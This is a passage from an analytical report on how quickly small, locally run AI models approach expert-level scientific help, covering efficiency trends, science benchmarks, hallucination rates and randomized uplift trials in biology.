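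The choice of test matters even more for small models than for large ones. Qwen and Nanbeige have the same overall score, but Nanbeige succeeded five times as often on terminal tasks, while Qwen led by 229 Elo points on professional tasks. Depending on the row, a forecaster could conclude that local models are a few months behind or much further back. Both models are well behind the current leaders on every row.

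Anyone comparing overall scores over time also has to check which version of the index they come from. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 52 points on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, but the model scores only 20 on version 5, which uses harder tests. On version 5, V4.1-Flash scores 33 and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model, scores 36.

Hegghammer's experience is a useful check on the benchmarks. Hegghammer finds Qwen3.8 27B stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025, which puts it less than 20 months behind, and estimates that it could do about 70% of the jobs for which Hegghammer uses AI agents. But Hegghammer can't always tell in advance which jobs those are, and so hesitates to use the model for anything important and urgent. Hegghammer thinks the gap between local models and the best ones grew in late 2025, when using software tools became central and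 many weak models turned out to be bad at it.

### Why models shrink

Most of the progress came from better training. Between June 2024 and July 2025, the best GPQA-Diamond score in Epoch AI's data for models of 27 to 33 billion weights rose from 36% to 74%. These models were all about the same size, so more computer memory can't explain the rise.

Much of the improvement came from teaching models to reason at length, often by distillation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% in September 2024, and four months later a version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 62%. By May 2025 DeepSeek had distilled an updated R1 into a model with only 8 billion weights, which scored 61% and slightly beat the 32-billion version on the Artificial Analysis index. In this case, the number of weights needed for nearly the same performance fell by three quarters in four months.

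Sparse designs, also called mixtures of experts, help in a different way. Models like V4.1-Flash use only some of their weights for each token. A card has to read all the active weights from its memory for every token it writes, so a model with fewer active weights can write faster. In April 2025 Alibaba released two closely comparable models. Qwen3 32B is dense, so it uses all its weights for every token, while Qwen3 30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. The sparse model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond and the dense one 67%, and they were two points apart on the Artificial Analysis index. The sparse model is slightly less capable but does about a tenth of the work per token.

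But a sparse model needs as much memory as a dense one with the same total number of weights, and it usually performs a bit worse. In late 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 14 points to K2 Horizon MoVA, a sparse model with 36 billion weights, compared with 20 for the two dense models in the table above. MiniCPM5, a smaller sparse model from China, scores 11. Its 15 billion weights, of which it uses 2.8 billion at a time, need only about 8 gigabytes, so it could run on many ordinary laptops. Meta's Muse Glimmer has twice as many weights as MiniCPM5 but scores 6, so size is a poor guide to quality when the training differs.

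Gundlach and colleagues found that dense open models were the cheapest way to get low scores on GPQA-Diamond, while sparse ones were cheaper for high scores. They suggest that making a model sparse, by dividing it into "experts", is worthwhile only when each expert reaches a certain size. The dense models in their sample stopped improving at about 60% correct. This is unlikely to be a hard limit, because EXAONE 4.0 is dense and reached 74%.

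Quantization makes a model smaller without retraining it. An RTX 5090 has room for about 11 billion weights at 16 bits each, or 42 billion at roughly four bits. At four bits, each weight can take only 16 different values instead of 65,536, so the model becomes slightly less precise. Developers can't repeat this gain many times. Going from four bits to two would almost double the number of weights that fit, but Epoch AI notes that such extreme quantization tends to reduce quality a lot. Users can also run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, but this makes it much slower.

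Memory on consumer graphics cards has grown slowly. The RTX 3090 had 24 gigabytes, and the RTX 5090, two generations later, has only a third more. The maximum number of weights that fit rose faster, from 27 billion on the 4090 to 42 billion on the 5090, because the cache and overhead stayed the same size, leaving all the extra memory for weights.

### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Each estimate holds performance fixed and measures how quickly some other quantity falls. They differ so much mainly because they measure different quantities.

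Ho, Denain and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Epoch AI's index, estimated that the training compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year. They used 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama to estimate how much a model's ability rises with training compute, then attributed the remaining improvement in other models to better methods. They left out distilled models because these learn from a stronger model and so benefit from compute outside their own training run.

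A more direct approach is to track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. For models released from 2023 to 2025 and scored on the Artificial Analysis index, this minimum fell about 16-fold a year using the median across score levels, and almost 60-fold using a weighted average. The data include distilled models. They also include models that developers tuned to the tests, which inflates the result. Rates for individual score levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, so the method shows that progress is fast much more reliably than it measures the rate.

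The estimate most relevant to local models is the "densing law", which Chaojun Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this law, the number of weights a model needs for a given performance halves about every three and a half months, or falls about elevenfold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a benchmark falls five- to tenfold a year. That fall reflects cheaper chips and stronger competition between providers as well as better models. To isolate the effect of better models, they looked only at open models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

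| Estimate | What falls | Yearly fall at fixed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute, without distilled models | About 6-fold |
| Lowest compute at each score | Training compute, with distilled models | 16- to 60-fold |
| Densing law | Number of weights | About 11-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a benchmark | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models | The same price, adjusted for hardware | About 3-fold |

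For a computer with a fixed amount of memory, only the densing law applies directly. Cheaper training lets more developers make a good model, but the model may still be too big to fit. A small model can also take a lot of computation to run if it writes ten times as much text before answering.

At elevenfold a year, the abilities of a model as large as Ergo would fit on an RTX 5090 after about 17 months, and those of a model as large as Kimi K3 after 21. The measured lags are shorter. On Epoch AI's index, local models in early 2026 were about four months behind open models of any size. This is probably both because small models' scores overstate their general ability and because the largest models contain many weights that these tests don't require.

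Prices also fell fastest for abilities that had recently been at the frontier, which is good news for anyone waiting for expert-level help. They fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores that Gundlach and colleagues examined, but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

### Who gains from greater efficiency

In the same data, the cost of running the newest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This is compatible with falling prices, because companies use greater efficiency to build more capable and more expensive models. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two separate effects of efficiency. It gives more people access to existing abilities, and it lets those with the most compute reach new ones. Local models benefit from the access effect, but by the time an old ability reaches their users, frontier models may have gained new ones.

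Whether the two groups end up close together is the subject of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). Its argument compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and better methods. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, restate the argument in terms of a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

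gap in loss = A × C_meek^(−α) − A × C_frontier^(−α)

Here C is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better chips and methods, and A and α are constants. Loss falls as C grows, but not below a floor. The frontier developer gets close to the floor sooner and then has little left to gain, so the meek developer catches up.

Suppose that better chips and methods multiply everyone's effective compute by four each year, and that the frontier developer also triples its spending each year while a "meek" developer's spending stays flat. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's errors takes roughly 90 times as much compute, which makes the scaling exponent α about 0.15. If the two developers start level, the gap between them grows for three and a half years, until it equals 21% of their starting loss. It then shrinks to 10% after ten years and just over 1% after twenty.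 The meek developer eventually catches up, but too late to help anyone who wants a good assistant this decade.

Fogelson and colleagues then show that the result depends on how one measures ability. They prove that the gap closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score, as long as more compute never lowers the score. On a measure without a maximum, given some mild conditions, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly. If the score rises in proportion to log C, as Epoch AI's index roughly does, the gap widens forever.

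The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose that a frontier model makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, a local model makes one in 100, and any mistake ruins a task. On a ten-step task, the frontier model succeeds 99% of the time and the local model 90%. The longest task that each completes half the time, its 50% horizon, is 693 steps for the frontier model and 69 for the local one. If both models become ten times as reliable, their success rates on the ten-step task rise to 99.9% and 99%, so the gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to about one. Their 50% horizons rise to 6,931 and 693 steps, so the gap in steps grows tenfold.

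Both descriptions can be right at once, as in chess. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer doesn't help against people, though it still helps against other chess programs.

Expert-level help is a fixed standard, like beating the world champion. A local model meets it once it can answer a question or plan an experiment as well as a trained specialist, however far ahead the frontier is by then. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about dangerous abilities for which most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a threshold. But a research group competing to make a discovery first needs a better model than its rivals have, and one as good as last year's frontier may be of little use to it.

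The theory doesn't quite fit home computers, because the meek developer has a fixed training budget, while the owner of a gaming card has a fixed amount of memory. This difference helps local models because a rich company can spend as much as it likes on training a small model and then give it away. But it also limits them, since a card with 32 gigabytes can hold only so much information, while the theory lets the meek developer's effective compute grow without limit. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that everyone eventually gets the benefit of better methods. They accept that companies may keep some methods secret, which would slow the catching up but not stop it.

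### What still doesn't fit

Factual knowledge seems to be the hardest thing to compress. On AA-Omniscience, a test of facts in which models may decline to answer, Qwen3.8 27B answered 17% of the questions correctly and Nanbeige 12%. Both declined most of the others (Nanbeige declined 71% of all questions), and only about 40% of the answers they gave were right. A scientist couldn't rely on either as a reference work.

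Nanbeige's other results, like the scores of DeepSeek's distilled models, suggest that making a model smaller reduces its reasoning ability less than its knowledge. Nanbeige scored 16% on the hard part of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, compared with 4% for Qwen. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, Nanbeige scored 7% and Qwen scored 15%. A local model can make up for some missing knowledge by searching the web or a collection of papers, but processing the text it finds takes memory beyond what is needed to store the model.

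The working cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's ceilings assume 8,000 tokens, but it notes that some reasoning models write 20,000 in a single answer, which raises the cache from 6.6 to about 15 GiB. The RTX 5090 then has room for only about 25 billion weights instead of 42 billion, and the RTX 4090 for 11 billion instead of 27 billion. Nanbeige's developers say it can handle 524,000 tokens. At Epoch AI's rate, a text that long would need a cache of more than 400 GiB, about 14 times the memory of an RTX 5090. Newer designs use much smaller caches, so this estimate overstates the problem, but a local model that has to hold several scientific papers and a long chain of reasoning in its cache can still run out of memory well before its advertised limit.

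Long reasoning also takes time. On the tasks in the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B wrote an average of 110,000 tokens per task and Nanbeige 158,000. Hegghammer's two cards run Qwen at a little over 50 tokens a second. At 50, Qwen's average task would take 37 minutes, and one as long as Nanbeige's would take 53. That may be fine for an overnight job, but it is tedious in a conversation. Epoch AI found that the length of reasoning models' answers was growing fivefold a year. If small models keep improving by thinking for longer, some of the gain in ability will come with slower answers.

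More memory would ease most of these problems, but it has become harder to buy because AI data centres have taken so much of the supply in 2026. The market researcher IDC expects the shortage to reduce sales of personal computers. Hegghammer has decided that going beyond 48 gigabytes isn't worth the several thousand pounds it would cost. Independent data centres now rent out the large open models for a tenth to a twentieth of what the leading closed ones cost, and Hegghammer uses one of these models, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, for almost everything.

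## How close models are to expert-level scientific work

An open model may do one scientific task very well and another badly, whether it is a large model that a scientist rents or a small one run at home. Researchers have built separate tests for answering specialist questions, carrying out well-defined calculations, finding out why an experiment failed, choosing which experiment to run, and completing a whole project. Frontier models now match or beat specialists on tests of each of these tasks except whole projects, where their clearest successes are in mathematics. Open-weight models are close behind frontier models on questions but much further behind on calculations. Few results exist for local models on scientific work other than answering questions.

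### Answering specialist questions

The best-known test is GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers, and tried to make them impossible to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were studying for one, got 65% right, or 74% leaving out errors that came to light afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, even with an average of more than half an hour on the web.

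GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 GPQA questions that both specialists who checked them got right and most non-specialists got wrong. Those specialists therefore have a perfect score on it, and the 65% that people often quote as its human baseline is for the full GPQA set. When OpenAI tested o1 in 2024, it recruited new experts with PhDs. They scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

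The table runs from closed models to local ones. Most of the scores come from Epoch AI, whose figure for o1 is three points, or about six questions, lower than OpenAI's.

| Date | Model | Type | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | Closed | 31% |
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini | Closed | 60% |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | Closed | 75% |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 (32 billion weights) | Local | 74% |
| Aug 2025 | Hunyuan 4B (4 billion weights) | Local | 61% |
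| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 90.5% |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 96.3% |

The date when local models reached expert level depends on the baseline. An earlier EXAONE model passed the original experts' 65% in March 2025, three and a half months after o1 came out. The first local model in Epoch AI's data to pass OpenAI's new experts did so in July, a little over seven months after o1. Hunyuan 4B matched o1-mini after 11 months, and it could run on an ordinary laptop instead of a gaming card because its weights take up little more than two gigabytes at four bits each.

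The argument's first three premises were true for this one kind of task by July 2025. A beginner who copied EXAONE's answers would have outscored people with PhDs.

That didn't make EXAONE an expert assistant. In a GPQA question, a specialist has already found the problem, stated it precisely and supplied the right answer along with three wrong ones. Someone who needs help with research usually has none of that, and can't tell which quarter of the model's answers are wrong. OpenAI cautioned in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that beating its experts did not imply that o1 was more capable than a person with a PhD. EXAONE's developers may also have tuned it to tests like GPQA. Qwen3.8 27B, a local model of similar size released a year later, still did badly on research-level physics problems and factual questions.

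A private test, which is harder to tune for, gives similar results for frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024 and later scored up to 60% higher than they did, or about 61%.

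GPQA-Diamond can no longer separate the best models. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the top 11 models all score between 93% and 95.5%, a spread of four or five questions. Specialists who reviewed the set for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable, leaving 191. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, the record in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, is equivalent to about 191 correct answers, so scores may have no room left to improve. CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks*, the source of Kimi K2.6's score, lists the leading closed model in April at 91.9%, less than two points ahead of Kimi.

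According to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, classic benchmarks use only text, are easy to mark, involve short tasks, and start out with human experts doing better than models. More informative tests have to give up at least one of these features.

### Carrying out a defined calculation

In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) introduced 57 new physics problems, from undergraduate to research level. The best models of the time did not solve most of the research-level problems. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations from across theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 right.

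Chandra and colleagues asked leading specialists for the hardest problems they could think of. The specialists had to know the answers, which had to be unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed the conditions. One problem changes a black hole calculation from five spacetime dimensions to four. The solver has to find the original paper, adapt its equations and write a program that handles the points where the equations break down. An author of the original paper needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, without AI, only a few other experts could have solved it, and they would have needed several days.

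These estimates are the closest thing to a human baseline, because nobody took the 50 problems as an exam. The marking also allows some comparison with experts. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong than in the final count. They then checked with the specialists who had set the problems and found that the mistakes were in the specialists' own solutions.

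| Agent | Type | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost per problem with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open-weight | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Each agent tried each problem only once in each condition. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, so its true success rate on problems like these could be anywhere from about 90% to over 99%. Its one failure was on a problem that required working backwards from a curve to an equation that would produce it, which none of the other agents solved either.

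Open-weight models solved about half of the problems, although they were within a few points of frontier models on GPQA-Diamond. Some of their mistakes would have been obvious to a specialist. On the black-hole problem, GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as did Gemini. The gap may be smaller for the best open models, since Chandra and colleagues didn't test Kimi K3, which has five times as many weights as V4.1-Flash. They expect that even the weakest agents would do much better if a physicist checked their work and asked for corrections, but a beginner couldn't supply those corrections.

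The two columns of scores also test literature work, because many of the problems depend on formulas from published papers. Web search made little difference. With it, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems and GLM solved five fewer, partly because GLM made a sign error early in a linked set of problems and carried it through. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A local model can memorise less, so it would depend more on finding and reading the right papers.

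It is easier to test how well a model reads papers than how well it judges them. Artificial Analysis runs a test of reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the length of one paper or several. A full literature review can require reading much more text, and Mozilla found the largest gap between open and closed models on very long texts. A reviewer also has to decide which papers to believe, and there is no answer key for scoring those decisions.

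A correct final number also doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out. On a problem whose answer nobody knows yet, a physicist has only the argument to rely on.

### Finding out why an experiment failed

Laboratory work goes wrong in ways that written instructions don't cover, and experienced colleagues are valuable largely because they can work out why. AISI tests this skill with private, open-ended questions about common problems in biology and chemistry experiments. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. A model first outperformed the experts in mid-2024. By late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested did so, and the best scored about 83% on the biology questions, almost 90% higher than the experts' score.

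AI judges marked these answers, and AISI says checking the quality of such judges is still a significant part of its work. A judge that rewards thoroughness could favour models, which tend to write more than a busy scientist would.

Another set of questions, about problems such as contamination and misread instruments, adds photographs because a beginner may not know how to describe what has gone wrong. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three groups of tasks. Models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory until mid-2025, when they outscored the experts for the first time.

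AISI reports only the best score to date, so it gives no figures for open-weight or local models. If open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the text questions, as they have recently on private tests, they would have passed the experts in roughly the first half of 2025. Fitting a capability on one graphics card has taken another three to nine months, so local models would have passed the experts between mid-2025 and early 2026. The true date could well be later, since this kind of advice draws on detailed knowledge, which small models lose first.

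Even a perfect test score wouldn't make a model as helpful as a colleague in the lab. The UK AI Security Institute says that knowledge alone is far from sufficient to match the support that PhD researchers give there. Part of that support is tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as noticing that a sample looks slightly wrong. A test question includes the relevant symptom, but a beginner at the bench may never mention it to the model. Another obstacle is wrong advice, which models often gave beginners in a 2025 trial, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026).

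### Choosing which experiment to run

It's hard to grade a choice of experiment without running the experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore tests choices in AI research, where a computer can run the experiments. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting the text that a language model learns from. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use a single data-centre chip for up to 40 hours.

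For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main score compares how much computing the human and the model need to reach the same result:

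compute multiplier = human's computing time / model's computing time

A model that takes 20 hours to do what takes the human 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This compares the model's average with the best human attempt, so its multiplier over a typical expert would probably be higher. The model's runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, most of it salary.

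The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, has doubled only about every 15 months. So the speed at which models match experts is improving much faster than their ability to surpass them.

The tasks also suit models because they usually return a clear score within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see the rule, so the lower figure is unfair to the model. With only four tasks, the drop could also be chance, though it is in the expected direction. Most scientists have to decide for themselves what counts as progress, and those in a laboratory may wait weeks to learn whether they have made progress.

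Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In their strongest attempts, the experts first measured how much the result varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also have trouble predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that random variation allows. At the current rate, the best models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030.

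None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented method, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed an existing method. The tasks may not require inventing a method, so they can't show whether models are less original than people.

The 20 models tested include three open-weight ones, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Jaffe and Sherburn left them out of the trend because these models weren't at the frontier when they came out.

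### Completing a project

A whole research project requires someone to decide what to study, when to give up and whether the result is worth having. Models have gone furthest in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues point to AI solutions to important problems that no human expert had solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which carried a million-dollar prize. Some of the people who prompted the models had no formal training in mathematics.

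When Chandra and colleagues wrote in October 2026, agents had not led a comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They attribute this to the order in which research happens. Physicists first build a theory, then look for a good question to ask about it, and only then turn the question into a calculation. If the calculation is too hard, a good physicist replaces it with an easier but equally interesting one. In their experience, current agents aren't good at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

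When the team prepared their own test, much of this work happened before a model saw a problem. One contributor asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. To get an answer that a program could mark, the team had to specify how the material responds and give values for the axion's mass and speed. Someone with an ill-defined problem has to make such choices alone, and a poor choice can make a correct calculation useless.

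Newer benchmarks resemble research projects more closely. *PHYRD* has 63 problems that involve reproducing published results in theoretical physics and 43 that involve extending them to new conditions. Models' remaining failures include missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as bad algebra. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) consists of 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, selected so that solutions are fairly easy to check. It provides the background and earlier progress for each problem, and models still don't have to find a problem worth solving.

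The evidence for laboratory biology is older. In 2025, AISI found that models could retrieve the parts for a common type of DNA design from online databases but struggled to complete the design from start to finish.

### Confident errors

An expert who doesn't know something will usually say so. Artificial Analysis measures whether models do the same with its factual test, AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly:

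hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) puts it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate varies so much between leading models that it must depend heavily on how developers train them, and general ability is a poor guide to it.

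Local models do surprisingly well on this measure. Nanbeige4.3-33B has a hallucination rate of only 19% because it declined most of the questions, but most of the answers it gave were wrong. A model that knows the answer to 60% of the questions and has GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% would be wrong in about 28% of the answers it gave. A user should care more about the share of given answers that are wrong, which depends on both how much the model knows and how often it guesses.

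The harm an error does depends on whether the user notices it. GPQA's non-specialists did little better than chance on its four-option questions, even though they were clever, had web access and took their time. They would presumably have had as much trouble checking a model's answers. Wrong answers can also be very convincing. For *FindTheFlaws*, specialists took GPQA questions and wrote flawed solutions meant to fool a non-specialist even after a web search.

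A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model gets each step of a job right with probability p, and that the user catches and corrects a share c of its mistakes:

chance that a step ends up right = p + (1 − p) × c

A model can reach expert level for a specialist well before it does for a beginner, because the specialist catches more of its mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time. A specialist who catches 80% of the mistakes raises that to 98% and completes the whole job in about 82% of attempts. A beginner who catches 10% of them raises it to only 91% and completes the job in about 39%. For the beginner to match the specialist's success rate, the model would need to get each step right about 97.8% of the time, making less than a quarter as many mistakes.

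Automatic checking can close much of this gap. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, regardless of the user's expertise, which helps explain how people without mathematical training have obtained new results. Similar checks work for programs and some calculations. In most laboratory work, the only comparable check is to do the experiment, so a beginner may spend weeks on a mistake that a specialist would have noticed when reading the plan.

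## What happens when people do science with a model's help

To measure how much a model helps people, researchers give it to one group and compare their results with those of similar people using only their usual resources. They call the difference uplift. These trials can show how many of the model's mistakes a beginner catches and whether the beginner asks the right question, which testing the model alone can't. Most of the trials concern biology, and several concern weapons, because worry about misuse prompted them. But much of what they measure is the ordinary skill of planning an experiment and getting it to work.

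### How an uplift trial works

The researchers divide participants into groups at random, which on average spreads talent, schooling and motivation evenly. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Anthropic argues that the internet is the right comparison because it is the most accessible alternative. The classroom exercises of 2023 had no internet-only group. Everyone gets the same task, and the graders don't know which group each result came from. The participants do know their group, because they can see whether they have the model.

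*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing each trial by its AI system, outcome, participants and comparison, instead of just calling it an uplift study. A result for students writing plans may not hold for chemists doing lab work.

The number of participants limits what a trial can detect. A common rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

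where d is the difference between the two groups' success rates and p is their average. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a model raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, 100 people per group are enough. If it raises the rate from 5% to 10%, the trial needs about 440 per group, even though the model has doubled people's chances. So when a small trial of a hard task finds no significant difference, the model may still have helped a lot.

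### The first trials

The research organisation RAND published one of the first trials in January 2024. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and sometimes refused to help.

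OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. Some people in each group used a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists scored 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. However, a trial with about 25 people in each comparison group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. A difference that large would put the average participant with GPT-4 above almost four fifths of those without it.

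### Beginners in a laboratory

Both of those trials ended with a written plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead reported on 153 beginners who spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Earlier hands-on trials were rare and had at most ten participants. Most of the beginners were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions, or about a month of full-time work.

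An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The tasks were goals without instructions, and participants had to work out which of the materials in stock they needed. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before handing them to the staff who assessed them.

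The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with anything from models cutting people's chances by about three quarters to models multiplying them by 2.6.

The trial was this imprecise because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the internet group's rate was 6.6%. They calculate that, at that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

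Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis designed after the results were in, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That analysis deserves less weight than the main outcome, which they had chosen in advance, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

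The result surprised people who knew the field. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the outcome, including superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
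| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know this work best, but their predictions were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard it was to learn. They overestimated beginners in general as well as the models.

### Much the same models on written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners many of the same models, such as OpenAI's o3, and found a large effect. The eight sets of biology tasks needed only a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and 17% for people with models, about a 3.4-fold difference. The researchers report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87),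 which seems to be a ratio of odds.

On three of the four tests that specialists had also taken, beginners with models beat specialists who had only the internet. The comparison favors the beginners, because the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the beginners had ample time. The sample was also small. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. A few participants found some of the questions online.

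The beginners often scored lower with a model's help than the model did alone. They would often have done better by copying the model's answer than by trying to improve on it, so their scores partly measure how much they trusted the model.

The largest trial, by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon, had more mixed results on written work. Its 527 participants, who had little or no training in the relevant field, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a model that Amazon had not yet released, another used the internet, and a third wrote a plan with the internet and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if some measure of quality rose significantly, by at least a tenth of its scale, both in plans written from scratch and in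 revised ones.

Only one of the four fields met this standard, but the standard is strict, so the other three results don't rule out smaller effects. The trial also shows that a model's apparent expertise is a poor guide to uplift. Specialists rated the instructions as expert-level in 69% of model-assisted plans in one field and 68% in another, but only the second field showed material uplift over a search engine.

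### Trained scientists

Most of the evidence on people with PhDs comes from Anthropic, which tests its own models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on biologists who had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol outside their specialty. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

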